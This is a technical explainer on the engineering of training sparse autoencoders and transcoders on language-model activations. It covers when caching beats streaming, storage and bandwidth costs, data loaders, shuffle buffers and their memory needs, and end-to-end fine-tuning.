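Reusing stored activations 7 or 8 times, the count from the released Gemma Scope SAEs, would save enough compute to pay for about 17 days of cloud storage if each run otherwise needed a full forward pass. For a site in the middle of the model, the savings would cover about half as long. For a team with its own cheap disks, almost any reuse is enough to justify storing activations.

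In the cloud, then, whether to store activations depends on how often training reads the cache. A day of storage costs 91 dollars and a full forward pass costs 240, so the cache is worth keeping only while a run reads it at least every two and a half days or so. A sweep can easily read it that often. Training a 16,384-feature transcoder on 8 billion tokens takes only about three H100-hours of arithmetic, so with fast enough disks a researcher could finish ten runs within two days and then delete the cache. The larger expense is keeping the cache between projects in case someone needs it.

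Storing activations is more worthwhile for larger models, because they do more computation for each activation value they produce. GPT-2 small's forward pass costs so little that keeping a 16-bit transcoder cache in the cloud saves money only if training rereads it at least every three hours or so.

For a CLT, cloud storage looks even worse. Activations for the 1 billion tokens in the Gemma 2 2B estimate would take up about 240 TB in 16-bit precision and cost 190 dollars a day to store. Regenerating them takes about three H100-hours and costs 9 dollars. The training run costs around 630 dollars, so one day of storage would add 30% to its cost, compared with 1.4% for streaming.

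Moving the data can cost more than storing it. Lindsey and colleagues advise keeping the disks and the GPUs in the same cloud, because providers charge heavily to move data out. At an assumed 50 dollars per terabyte, moving the 115 TB cache out once would cost 5,750 dollars, about 24 times the price of regenerating it. In the cost model, $R$ would then be larger than $F$, so caching would not save money however many times the data was reused.

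### A measured break-even curve

Draye and colleagues support both modes in CLT-Forge. To compare them, they timed computing activations on the fly, generating a cache, and reading from a finished one. Reading was the fastest, while generating a cache took extra time, once, to convert the activations to a storable form and write them out. They then plotted the training time with a cache, relative to streaming, against the average reuse count. The plot has one curve for each number of workers writing the cache in parallel, with a mark at the reuse count where caching becomes faster.

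The curves follow from a simple formula. If one worker takes time $g$ to generate and write a token's activations, $n$ workers share the job, streaming takes time $f$ per token and reading takes time $\ell$, then the break-even reuse count is

$$r^* = \frac{g/n}{f - \ell}.$$

Adding workers reduces $g/n$ and therefore the break-even count, which is why Draye and colleagues say that parallel generation quickly repays the one-time cost.

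This comparison measures elapsed time and leaves out money, including the cost of storage. Eight workers finish the cache in an eighth of the time one worker would take, but they use the same number of GPU-hours, and a researcher who has eight workers could also use them to speed up streaming. The curves are useful to someone with spare GPUs and free disk space who wants results soon, but they don't show which mode is cheaper.

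The choice may hardly affect how long a single CLT run takes either. Draye and colleagues trained their CLT for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. Llama's forward passes take about $7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, which is less than half an hour on one H100 at half its peak speed. At a tenth of peak speed, they would take about two GPU-hours, or 1.5% of the total.

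Draye and colleagues recommend streaming for rapid experimentation, such as trying out architectures and hyperparameters, while Lieberum and colleagues found caching most useful for much the same purpose. The difference is probably due to the length of the runs. Building a cache takes longer than training for a few short trials, but dozens of long runs on the same tokens save enough time to make up for it.

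Compression would reduce the storage bill in proportion. However, Draye and colleagues also report that their 8-bit format shrinks the cache by at most a factor of 3.6 and introduces a 12.5% reconstruction error, a less favourable result than the one in the previous section. The compressed data may therefore be noticeably worse.

### Streaming at EleutherAI

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, designed its main library for training SAEs and transcoders to stream activations, computing them on the fly. According to the documentation, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, this lets the library handle very large models and datasets with no storage overhead, but makes it slower to try different hyperparameters on the same data. The documentation lists caching as a possible future feature.

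The library reduces this disadvantage by training on many layers at once. One example command trains an SAE on every second layer of Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 32 layers. It assigns the SAEs for different layers to different GPUs, uses a context length of 2,048 tokens and keeps 192 features active per token. On a machine with eight GPUs, it needs no more than 48 GB of memory per GPU. A single forward pass provides activations for all 16 SAEs. If each SAE has 32 features per dimension, as in EleutherAI's released SAEs for this model, the pass takes about 16% as much compute as training them. The library can train transcoders the same way if the user adds one option to the command.

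The example also loads Llama in 8-bit precision to save memory, so the SAEs learn from a slightly different model than the original. Streaming can therefore introduce rounding errors too.

EleutherAI also maintains a version of the library for CLTs, called clt-training. Lindsey and colleagues describe how it keeps memory use low.

1. Each GPU runs its own copy of the language model on different text.
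2. When the models reach an MLP layer, the GPUs exchange its inputs and outputs, so that each group of GPUs sharing one CLT has the same tokens.
3. Each GPU computes its own share of the CLT's features, and the GPUs exchange only the active ones.
4. The trainer predicts that layer's MLP output and computes the gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights) before the language model moves on to the next layer.

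The fourth step works because a CLT's prediction for a layer uses only features from that layer and earlier ones. The trainer can discard the layer's full activations early and keep the much smaller lists of active features. Each GPU can hold its own copy of the language model because a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters takes up little memory compared with a CLT.

Lindsey and colleagues say that this design uses less memory and simpler code than an activation buffer. But the trainer can't shuffle tokens from different texts. For a CLT, streaming adds very little to the training compute, which is a strong argument for this design.

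### Why some CLT teams store activations anyway

Ameisen and colleagues also trained CLTs, but they stored their activations. One likely reason is that they shuffle individual tokens, which is easiest when all the tokens are already on disk. Another is that runs on the same model could reuse the stored activations if they used the same text. They trained CLTs with between 300,000 and 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and on a smaller 18-layer model they trained CLTs of several sizes as well as per-layer transcoders for comparison. They don't compare the resources needed for storing and streaming.

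They point out that collecting activations from every layer takes the same FLOPs as collecting from one layer, since the model does the same forward pass, but uses network bandwidth in proportion to the number of layers. They optimised their collection code for this case. The FLOPs are equal only if the forward pass runs to the end of the model in both cases. A collector that needs only an early layer can stop there and skip the remaining computation.

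A cache also separates running the language model from training. The two jobs can use different hardware and software, and the model's weights don't take up memory on the training GPUs. This matters more for very large models, which would be hard to fit on the same GPUs as the trainer even when streaming would otherwise be the better choice. The interpretability company Goodfire added activation collection to an optimised inference server (software for running a model efficiently) so that it could work with Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters.

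*Cross-Layer Coding* requires a cache, though streaming is planned. Users can read the activations from a local disk or a server. The library's recommended procedure is to train with a TopK variant and then convert the result to JumpReLU, so users also need stored activations after training to set each feature's threshold.

### When training needs the live model

Cached activations are enough to train a transcoder to reduce its reconstruction error. But errors of the same size can affect the language model's predictions by different amounts, depending on their direction. End-to-end training measures this effect and adjusts the transcoder to reduce it, so the language model has to run during training.

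McDougall and colleagues used the method for *Gemma Scope 2*. They first trained their SAEs and transcoders on reconstruction error, then briefly fine-tuned a few of them end-to-end. For a transcoder, each update goes as follows.

1. The original model reads a text and produces its probabilities for every next token, $p$.
2. The model reads the same text with the transcoder's output in place of the MLP layer's output and produces new probabilities, $\hat{p}$.
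3. The trainer computes the KL divergence between $p$ and $\hat{p}$, a measure of how far the probabilities have moved. It is zero if they are identical.
4. Gradients pass back through the later layers of the language model to the transcoder. Only the transcoder's weights change.

The loss combines the KL divergence with the usual reconstruction error, MSE:

$$L = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}(p, \hat{p})}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

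The two terms can differ greatly in size, so $\alpha$ rescales the KL term to match the reconstruction error. Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant when computing gradients. The researcher sets $\beta$, the relative weight of the KL term, and $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training on reconstruction error. Because of the rescaling, $L$ is always almost equal to the MSE. The KL term affects only the gradients, so a researcher has to track the KL divergence separately to see whether the fine-tuning works.

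A cache made in advance can't contain $\hat{p}$, because it depends on the transcoder's current weights and changes with every update. Shuffled activations can't be used to compute it either, because the later attention layers need all the tokens of a text in order. A cache could hold the original probabilities, but Gemma's vocabulary has around 256,000 tokens, so they would take about half a megabyte per token of text in 16-bit precision. The MLP input and output at one layer of Gemma 2 9B take 14 kilobytes per token.

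End-to-end training also takes more compute than ordinary streaming. For a transcoder halfway up a model with $P$ parameters, ordinary streaming runs half the model and takes about $P$ FLOPs per token. End-to-end training needs one full forward pass for the original probabilities ($2P$), a second forward pass through the upper half with the transcoder in place ($P$), and a backward pass through the upper half ($P$). The total is four times as much, not counting the transcoder itself. So it makes sense to train on stored activations first and use the live model only for a short fine-tuning phase.

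Streaming libraries can add end-to-end training more easily because they already run the language model. Sparsify offers it as an experimental option, with a loss based on either the KL divergence or how well the altered model predicts the actual next token. Lindsey and colleagues list easy end-to-end fine-tuning as one advantage of clt-training.

The benefit for circuit analysis is uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of skip transcoders for GPT-2 with all of them in the model at once. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and the FVU rose only slightly, from 0.226 to 0.23. But the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. This score measures how much of the influence on the output researchers can trace back through the transcoders' features to the input tokens, rather than to reconstruction errors. Lindsey and colleagues did not pursue the method further, but they suggest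 that a higher weight on the reconstruction error, or a different end-to-end loss, might have worked better. Draye and colleagues tried optimising the replacement score directly and found the results unstable and noisy.

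## Reading a cache fast enough

A cache saves time only if the disks can deliver activations as fast as the trainer uses them. When they can't, the chips sit idle between updates. Most trainers load the next batch while the current one trains, so each update takes as long as the slower of the two jobs.

### How much data the trainer needs per second

Take the 131,000-feature SAE that Lieberum and colleagues trained at 45 milliseconds per batch. They don't name the language model, but they say the chips reached 50.8% of their peak speed, which fits the 3,584-number vectors of Gemma 2 9B. A batch of 4,096 such vectors in 32-bit precision then requires

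$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 3{,}584 \times 4\ \text{bytes}}{0.045\ \text{s}} \approx 1.3\ \text{GB per second}.$$

This is about 1.2 GiB per second, in line with their statement that training needs more than 1 GiB per second. A transcoder that reads both inputs and outputs needs 2.6 GB per second. From a disk that reads 500 MB per second, loading the SAE's batch would take 117 milliseconds and leave the chips idle 62% of the time. The transcoder's batch would take 235 milliseconds and leave them idle 81% of the time.

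The required rate for any per-layer transcoder follows from the 6-FLOP rule. With $F$ features and vectors of $d$ numbers, training takes about $12Fd$ FLOPs per token, and the token's input and output take $2db$ bytes at $b$ bytes per number. If the hardware achieves $C$ FLOPs per second, the trainer must read

$$\frac{2db \times C}{12Fd} = \frac{bC}{6F}\ \text{bytes per second}.$$

The required read speed doesn't depend on the language model's width, because the data and the arithmetic per token both scale with it. Narrower transcoders need faster reads because they do less arithmetic per token. On one H100 at half its peak speed with a 16-bit cache, a transcoder with 16,384 features needs about 10 GB per second, one with 131,072 features needs 1.3 GB per second, and one with a million needs 0.16 GB per second. Training the narrowest of these on 8 billion tokens of Gemma 2 9B takes about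 three hours of arithmetic, but reading the data at 1 GB per second takes 32 hours. Sparse kernels would widen this gap, because they shorten the update without reducing the data.

A CLT needs far more data per token, but each update takes much longer. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B on 307 million tokens in 17 hours and 35 minutes, or 1.7 seconds per batch of 8,192 tokens. The inputs and outputs of all 16 layers take up 131 KB per token in a 16-bit format, so training used about 0.64 GB of uncompressed data per second. Reading the 4 TB compressed cache over the same period requires only 63 MB per second, although the processors still have to unpack it fast enough to supply the full 0.64 GB per second.

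| Training run | Bytes per token | Tokens per second | Uncompressed data per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE, Gemma 2 9B, eight TPUv3 chips, 32-bit | 14,336 | 91,000 | 1.3 GB |
| Transcoder at the same speed | 28,672 | 91,000 | 2.6 GB |
| CLT, Llama-3.2-1B, eight H100s, 16-bit | 131,072 | 4,850 | 0.64 GB |
| CLT, GPT-2 small, eight H100s, 32-bit | 73,728 | 11,500 | 0.84 GB |

The last row is based on a second run by Draye and colleagues, which processed 209 million tokens in just over five hours, and on the assumption that the cache was in 32-bit precision, like the training.

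The amount of data grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the number of decoder weights grows with the square of the number of layers. With the same hardware and the same number of features per layer, a CLT for a model with $L$ layers therefore needs $4/(L+3)$ times as much data per second as a per-layer transcoder, or about a fifth as much for 16 layers. But the Llama run was also slow for its hardware, reaching roughly a tenth of the GPUs' peak speed or somewhat less. A trainer that reached half of peak would need 3 to 4 GB per second, so anyone who optimises a CLT's arithmetic will probably have to speed up the loading too.

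### Why disks fall short of their rated speed

A disk reaches its rated speed only when it reads long stretches of data in order. A hard drive takes around 10 milliseconds to reach a random position, so fetching 4,096 scattered vectors from one drive would take about 40 seconds. Solid-state drives are much faster at this, but the overhead of many small reads still slows them down.

OSU NLP Group's *Module saev.data*, part of the documentation for a library that trains SAEs on vision models, reports loading speeds for a dataset of 128 million examples (2.9 TB). Loading examples in random order reached about 500 per second, and a first attempt at loading them in order reached about 4,500. The disk could read 800 MB per second, or about 35,000 examples, so a full pass should have taken an hour, but it took nearly eight with the sequential loader. Software between the disk and the trainer probably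 caused the extra time, so a disk's rated speed is a poor guide to how fast a loader will run. These problems don't depend on what the vectors represent, so they should affect transcoders equally.

Lieberum and colleagues stored their activations as raw bytes in shards (large files) of 10 to 20 GiB. At 1.3 GB per second, one trainer reads a shard in 8 to 16 seconds, so the disk spends almost all its time reading rather than finding the next file.

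Researchers also reread the cache after training to find the texts that activate each feature. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes doing this for SAEs with millions of features, on 100 million tokens. Showing a feature in context required its activations on the tokens around its strongest examples, which were scattered across the dataset. At first, each job handled some of the features and had no easy way to read only the data it needed. Anthropic's interpretability team solved this by adding an earlier pass in which each job takes one slice of the dataset and copies the activations needed for each group of features into a separate file. The same method would work for transcoders and would need only the MLP inputs, because those alone determine which features are active.

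### Gemma Scope's shared data servers

If five SAEs for the same site had each read the disk separately, they would have needed 6.5 GB per second. Lieberum and colleagues put servers between the disks and the trainers so that one disk read could supply all of them.

1. Each site in each layer has several servers. Each server handles one contiguous slice of the data, so they can read different parts of the dataset in parallel.
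2. A server loads activations from its slice into a buffer in memory, which holds a fixed number of batches.
3. Trainers request batches from the servers as they need them, and all the trainers for that site share the same buffers.
4. As requests come in, the server keeps reading new data and replaces the oldest batches in its buffer.
5. Each trainer records which batches it has already used. If it falls behind and misses some, the servers can go through the dataset again and supply them.

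Trainers fall behind when they crash, when their chips are reassigned to another job, or when they train wider SAEs. A trainer that stops for ten minutes misses about 13,000 batches at 45 milliseconds each. Keeping them in memory would take almost 800 GB, so replaying them later from disk is much more practical. The servers reduce disk reads but not network traffic, because each of the five trainers receives a copy of every batch.

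The drawback is that trainers running at different speeds receive different data, or the same data in a different order. Lieberum and colleagues found the gain in efficiency well worth this. They are probably right for comparisons of average performance, since batch order should have little effect on FVU or L0 after billions of tokens.

Comparisons of individual features are less safe. Yeung's SAEs learned a somewhat different set of features after even a tiny change to the data, and reordering the data is a much larger change. If a feature appears in one SAE and not in another with a different sparsity setting, the order of the data may be the cause. The same should be true of transcoders. To isolate the effect of a setting, a researcher can use the same data order for all runs, or repeat one setting with several seeds to see how much the features vary anyway. *Gemma Scope 2* allows the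 second check for some layers, because McDougall and colleagues released versions with different random seeds for one combination of width and sparsity.

The OSU library avoids the problem by training many SAEs at once on one large GPU. According to the OSU NLP Group's *Package saev*, loading activations from disk is the slow part of training, and SAEs are small enough for several to share a GPU and the same data. A researcher can give each SAE a different learning rate or sparsity penalty while training them all on identical batches.

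This method would suit narrow transcoders. A 16,384-feature transcoder for Gemma 2 9B takes about 2 GB of GPU memory for its weights, gradients and optimiser state in 32-bit precision, so ten fit easily on an H100. Since they share the GPU's compute, each runs at a tenth of the speed, and the group needs only 1 GB of data per second instead of 10. However, all ten have to run at the same pace, as SAEs do when one forward pass feeds many of them.

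### Splitting a transcoder across several chips

With several chips, the data each chip needs from the loader depends on how the trainer divides the work. Under data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the transcoder and trains on a different part of the batch, and the chips then average their gradients. Under feature sharding, a form of tensor parallelism, each chip holds some of the features and needs the whole batch. It computes its features' contribution to the predicted MLP output, and the chips add up their contributions.

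In CLT-Forge, workers load different chunks of the cache under data parallelism but the same chunks under feature sharding. If eight workers each read and unpacked their own copy of the same chunks, the Llama run would need 5.1 GB of uncompressed data per second instead of 0.64 GB. It is more efficient for one worker to read each chunk and send it to the others over the fast links between GPUs.

Lieberum and colleagues used data parallelism for their SAEs with 16,384 features and feature sharding for the wider ones. Updates to the narrow SAEs are so short that copying the batch from main memory to the chips becomes the bottleneck. If the update time shrinks in proportion to the width, a step takes about 5.6 milliseconds. Feature sharding gives every chip the full batch, which would mean copying 10 GB per second to each. Data parallelism divides the batch among eight chips, reducing the rate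 to 1.3 GB per second for each.

Data parallelism requires a lot of communication for wide SAEs because the chips have to exchange gradients for every weight. With 131,072 features on Gemma 2 9B, the gradients take up 3.8 GB per update in 32-bit precision, compared with 59 MB for the batch. Lieberum and colleagues recommend dividing the batch only until copying the data is slightly faster than the update. A transcoder has twice as much data to copy and roughly the same amount of arithmetic, so it should need the batch divided further than an SAE of the same width does.

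CLTs generally have to be split across GPUs. The one for Llama-3.2-1B has over 20 billion weights, and a single 80 GB GPU can't hold those along with their gradients and optimiser state. McDougall and colleagues also split the decoder weights of their multi-layer models across many devices, and they divided the batch as little as possible to avoid exchanging gradients. Their batches grew in proportion to the number of layers.

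### Network traffic when every layer is needed

Feature sharding moves much of the load from the disks to the network. Ameisen and colleagues say that training a CLT takes the same FLOPs per chip as training a per-layer transcoder but uses more network bandwidth, by a factor equal to the number of layers. They fill a fixed fraction of each chip's memory with weights in both cases, so the arithmetic per chip is the same for a given batch. But the CLT's chips receive activations from every layer and must combine their predictions for every layer. Ameisen and colleagues advise spending more time on measuring and optimising network operations when training CLTs.

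They also describe another split that they haven't implemented. The encoder would still be split by feature, but each chip would predict only some of the numbers in the MLP output, using the active features from all the chips. The chips would then exchange short lists of active features instead of complete predictions. This could also reduce the data to load, since each chip would need all the inputs but only its own part of the targets. With eight chips, each would receive about 56% as much data as before.

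Writing the cache also takes more bandwidth with each added layer, even though a full forward pass computes every layer anyway. An H100 running Gemma 2 9B at half its peak speed can process about 27,500 tokens per second. At that rate, the MLP inputs and outputs in 16-bit precision come to 0.39 GB per second for one layer and 16.6 GB per second for all 42, which is more than a 100-gigabit-per-second network link can carry.

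Tilde Research ran into this limit with *Activault*, its open-source tool for storing activations in the cloud. Faster software for running the language model hardly reduced the total time, because it produced activations much faster than they could be saved. A forward pass that needs few FLOPs can therefore still take a long time if its output has to be written to a cache.

### Reading from object storage

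Cloud object storage keeps files on remote servers and sends them in response to web requests. It is cheaper than renting fast disks, and several researchers can use the same cache. A single download is usually too slow for training, but many downloads in parallel can be fast enough.

One open-source loader for SAEs reads activations from Amazon's object store, S3. Its public cache holds 678 million tokens' worth of activations from the residual stream after layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Amazon's standard download tools never sustained more than 250 MB per second on the rented machine. The loader exceeded 1,000 MB per second with the following design:

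1. The machine is in the same Amazon region as the cache.
2. The loader sends requests directly to S3 over unencrypted HTTP, which was about 40% faster than the encrypted version.
3. Several processes run on different processor cores, and each keeps many requests open at once.
4. The processes write what they download into one large block of shared memory, and the trainer reads it from there without another copy between processes.

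At first, this speed was of no use because an ordinary TopK SAE with 24,576 features could process only about 50 MB per second on the machine's small GPU. The developer switched to a design that divides the features into 32 groups and uses only one group for each token. This raised the speed to around 550 MB per second, and training on 300 million tokens took 26 minutes, not counting the time to generate the activations. The speedup came from combining the faster loader with a different SAE, so an ordinary transcoder on the same GPU would gain little from the loader alone.

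At 1,000 MB per second, reading 300 million tokens in 32-bit precision takes about 15 minutes for the SAE, 31 minutes for a transcoder's inputs and outputs, and just over six hours for a CLT's. The CLT rate is about 13,600 tokens per second, slightly faster than Draye and colleagues trained theirs on eight H100s. So a loader of this kind could supply a CLT for GPT-2 small, but it would probably be too slow for a fast per-layer transcoder on a modern GPU.

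Paired data also has to stay aligned. Tilde Research's tool, inspired by this loader, saves each recording point in its own directory, in large files that combine many batches. While the trainer works through one file, the tool downloads the next. Tilde Research say downloads should never hold up training after the first 30 seconds, but they don't give measured speeds. With this layout, a transcoder needs two readers that go through their files in the same order. If one skips a file, every later pair is wrong. Putting inputs and outputs in the same file removes this risk.

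When a cache holds several layers, the best file layout depends on what the researcher wants to train. Data for a CLT loads fastest if each file contains all the layers for a group of tokens. With that layout, a researcher training a single per-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small would have to download 12 times as much data as the training uses, unless each layer is stored as a contiguous block within the file. S3 can send part of a file, so one cache with such blocks could work efficiently for both designs.

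Replaying stored activations can further reduce the load on remote storage, if it harms transcoders as little as Koriagin and colleagues found it harms SAEs. A 16-bit transcoder cache for 500 million tokens of Gemma 2 9B takes about 7 TB, which fits on a local solid-state drive. A training run of 8 billion tokens could download the cache once and read it 16 times. This would cut network traffic to a sixteenth, but the local drive would still have to keep up with the trainer.

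## Shuffling activations and the memory it takes

A language model produces activations one text at a time. If the trainer used them in that order, a batch of 4,096 activations might come from only four texts of 1,024 tokens each. Most pipelines therefore mix activations from many texts before training, which requires either a large pool in memory or extra passes over the data on disk.

### Why neighbouring tokens make a poor batch

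Activations from the same text resemble each other because attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. In an article about ferries, for example, most positions carry some information about the subject, the language and the style. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) give this correlation as their reason for shuffling the activations used to train *Llama Scope*, a suite of SAEs and transcoders for Llama-3.1-8B.

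Each training update averages the gradient over a batch, and similar tokens make that average less reliable. Suppose every token contributes a number with variance $\sigma^2$, two tokens from the same text have correlation $\rho$, and different texts are independent. With $n$ tokens in the batch and $k$ from each text, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr).$$

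Independent tokens would give $\sigma^2/n$, so the batch is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens. Pollsters use the same formula when they interview several people in each household.

If we assume $\rho = 0.05$, the batch from four texts is worth $4{,}096 / (1 + 1{,}023 \times 0.05)$, or about 79 independent tokens. Longer texts would hardly help, since one text can't be worth more than $1/\rho = 20$ independent tokens.

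A pool of a million activations holds about 977 such texts. In a random batch from that pool, each token shares its text with an average of 4.2 others instead of 1,023. Replacing $k-1$ with 4.2 shows that the batch is equivalent to about 3,400 independent tokens.

In practice the correlation differs between features. It should be close to zero for a feature that responds to semicolons and close to one for a feature that is active throughout French texts. If 1% of texts are French, about 96% of the four-text batches contain no French, and most of the rest contain 1,024 French tokens from a single text. If that text is about cycling, the update may pull the French feature towards cycling. A batch from the million-activation pool contains about 41 French tokens from up to ten texts.

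The mix of texts in a batch matters more with some activation functions. BatchTopK keeps the largest feature values in the whole batch, so some tokens can have more active features than others. If a batch has only four texts, one unusual text can take a large share of the active features and leave fewer for the other three.

These effective sizes apply to a single update. Over a whole run, shuffled and unshuffled training use the same tokens, so shuffling adds no information and only spreads each text over more updates. A lower learning rate has a similar effect because it averages over more batches, so tuning it carefully might recover much of the benefit lost by not shuffling. But the run would probably need more updates, and an unshuffled batch takes as much compute as a shuffled one.

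Shuffling also can't make up for a shortage of texts. Koriagin and colleagues use the word "buffer" for a stored set of activations that training replays many times, not for a shuffle buffer, and they don't test shuffling. They note that $U$ independent activations would miss a feature of frequency $p$ with probability $(1-p)^U$, but that real activations are correlated. For a feature tied to a topic, the number of texts matters more than the number of activations. A stored set of 20 million activations from 1,024-token texts covers about 19,500 texts, so it has a 14% chance of missing a topic that comes up in one text in 10,000.

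### Full and partial shuffles

In a full shuffle, any activation in the dataset can end up next to any other. This requires all the activations to be on disk first. Anthropic's interpretability team had trouble with this step when their SAE training data reached 100 TB. In their first method, each job read the entire dataset and wrote out its own share of the shuffled result, which eventually took days. They replaced it with a shuffle in several passes:

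1. Each job reads a different part of the dataset, shuffles it in memory and deals it out into, say, 100 files.
2. The first files from all the jobs together form a random hundredth of the data, the second files form another hundredth, and so on.
3. If one of these groups fits in memory, a job loads it, shuffles it and writes the final order.
4. If a group is too large, the jobs repeat the first two steps on that group.

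With 100 GB of memory per job and 100 files, two passes can shuffle 10 TB and three can shuffle 1 PB. The 100 TB dataset therefore needs three passes, which read 300 TB in total. With the same memory per job, the older method would have used a thousand jobs and read 100 PB.

The disk traffic is still considerable. A 32-bit transcoder cache of 8 billion tokens for one layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 229 TB, so three passes would read and write a total of 1.4 PB, six times as much as a training run reads. But every later run on the same cache can reuse one full shuffle.

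A bucket shuffle takes less memory. The pipeline collects a fixed number of activations, called a bucket, shuffles them and moves on to the next bucket. Lieberum and colleagues used buckets of about a million activations. At their batch size of 4,096, each bucket supplies about 244 batches. If the texts are 1,024 tokens long, all of those batches come from the same thousand or so texts.

A rolling buffer also holds a limited pool, but the pipeline refills it before it is empty, so activations from old and new texts mix. This suits streaming. The least thorough way to shuffle is to choose texts at random and keep all the tokens of each text in the same batch.

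Buckets and rolling buffers only mix texts that are close together in the corpus. If the corpus has all its code first and all its news afterwards, a pool of a million activations will contain only one or the other. Researchers can avoid this by shuffling the texts before running the language model on them. This is easy because 8 billion tokens stored as 4-byte integers take only 32 GB.

The table gives the number of independent tokens in a batch of 4,096 for three assumed correlations, with texts of 1,024 tokens in random order.

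| Method | $\rho = 0.01$ | $\rho = 0.05$ | $\rho = 0.2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole texts | 365 | 79 | 20 |
| Rolling buffer of 100,000 | 3,200 | 1,700 | 620 |
| Buckets of a million | 3,900 | 3,400 | 2,200 |
| Rolling buffer of a million | 4,000 | 3,600 | 2,600 |
| Full shuffle of 8 billion | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

At the two lower correlations, a pool of a million comes close to a full shuffle. At a correlation of 0.2, a full shuffle gives 1.6 to 1.8 times as many independent tokens as that pool, so a larger pool could be worthwhile for features that follow the topic of a text.

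### How a rolling buffer works

SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs, has a function called `mixing_buffer` that works as follows:

1. It collects activations from the language model, in text order, until the buffer is full.
2. It shuffles the whole buffer.
3. It hands out half of the buffer as training batches and keeps the other half.
4. It refills the buffer with new activations, shuffles everything again and repeats.

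Each activation has a 50% chance of leaving the buffer in each round, so about half of a text's tokens leave in the first round, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third. By the time the last ones leave, many newer texts have entered the buffer. In the long run, a token in the buffer is accompanied by about two-thirds as many tokens from its own text as it would be in a bucket of the same size. A rolling buffer of a million activations therefore mixes as well as buckets of 1.5 million.

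The researcher can set the size directly or through three other settings. The sample run in SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* passes 16 texts through the model at a time, uses 256 tokens per text and keeps 64 such groups in the buffer:

$$64 \times 16 \times 256 = 262{,}144\ \text{activations.}$$

These activations come from 1,024 texts, while a million activations at 1,024 tokens per text would come from about 977. How well a buffer mixes activations depends on how many texts they come from, so shorter contexts allow a smaller buffer, but they also change what the transcoder learns.

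Rolling buffers are also useful with a cache. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes SAEs trained on 300 million cached tokens with a buffer of roughly 500,000. The loader shuffles across the cache's files and refills the buffer when training has used half of it. Shuffling across files mixes texts that are too far apart in the cache for a buffer alone to combine.

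### How much memory the buffer needs

The formula for cache size from earlier also gives the size of a shuffle buffer, with the number of activations in the buffer in place of the number in the dataset. A buffer of a million input-output pairs from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, at 4 bytes per number, takes

$$10^6 \times (3{,}584 + 3{,}584) \times 4 \approx 29\ \text{GB.}$$

An SAE needs half of that. For a CLT on all 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, at 2 bytes per number, the buffer takes

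$$10^6 \times 16 \times (2{,}048 + 2{,}048) \times 2 \approx 131\ \text{GB.}$$

| Buffer of a million tokens | 32-bit | 16-bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoder, one layer of GPT-2 small | 6 GB | 3 GB |
| Transcoder, one layer of Gemma 2 9B | 29 GB | 14 GB |
| CLT, GPT-2 small | 74 GB | 37 GB |
| CLT, Llama-3.2-1B | 262 GB | 131 GB |
| CLT, Gemma 2 9B | 1,204 GB | 602 GB |

A simple implementation of shuffling briefly doubles peak memory use because it writes the shuffled activations to a new array before deleting the old one. Shuffling a list of row numbers and fetching the rows batch by batch avoids the second copy.

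The 16-bit buffer for one layer of Gemma 2 9B fits on an 80 GB GPU next to a narrow transcoder. The one for the Llama CLT doesn't fit on a single GPU. It can go in the server's main memory, but then the trainer has to copy every batch to the GPUs. Training on several layers at once also requires a larger buffer. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a streaming setup that trains the SAEs for all the chosen layers of a model at the same time, with a buffer of a million tokens. The paper calls the result a "reasonably uniform shuffle" but reports no measurement of it.

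A researcher could also save memory by keeping only a random eighth of each text's tokens. A buffer of 125,000 activations would then cover as many texts as the full buffer of a million, and the batches would be just as well mixed. For the Llama CLT, this would reduce the buffer from 131 GB to 16 GB.

However, the language model then has to process eight times as much text to supply the same number of training tokens. For the Llama CLT, whose forward passes take about 1.5% of the GPU time, this would add around 10% to the total GPU time, and the CLT would also learn from eight times as many texts. For a 16,384-feature transcoder in the middle of Gemma 2 9B, the forward pass already takes 13 times as much compute as the training step, so keeping only one token in eight would take far too much compute.

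Shuffling an existing cache on disk lets trainers read the files in order with only a few batches in memory. Several trainers can share the same shuffled copy, whereas with a rolling buffer each independent training job needs its own pool.

### One permutation for inputs, outputs and layers

A transcoder's inputs and outputs must stay paired, so the code should draw one random permutation and apply it to both, or store each pair as a single row.

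A CLT needs the same permutation for every layer. If the code keeps each layer's inputs and outputs together but shuffles each layer separately, features can still learn to predict the output of their own layer. But their decoder vectors for later layers are trained to predict the outputs for unrelated tokens, so they learn nothing useful. The result is a set of per-layer transcoders with many wasted weights. This mistake is harder to spot than a mismatch between inputs and outputs, because the error still falls during training, while a mismatch leaves a transcoder unable to do better than predicting the mean output.

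Two checks catch these errors. The code can pass some of the shuffled inputs through the frozen MLP layer and confirm that the results match the stored outputs, up to rounding. For a CLT, it can store a text and position number with each layer's rows and confirm that the numbers match across layers. Per-layer transcoders trained separately can use a different permutation for each layer.

### Evidence that shuffling helps

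The only direct report on shuffling for transcoders comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who shuffled individual tokens for their cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). They say not shuffling led to "significantly worse performance", but they give no numbers and don't describe how they tested it. They suspect that various partial shuffles would work as well as a full one.

Lieberum and colleagues, who used million-activation buckets, similarly speculated that a perfect shuffle wouldn't improve the results much. They said they hadn't checked this systematically and invited others to do so. The effective sample sizes above support both guesses unless the correlation within texts is high.

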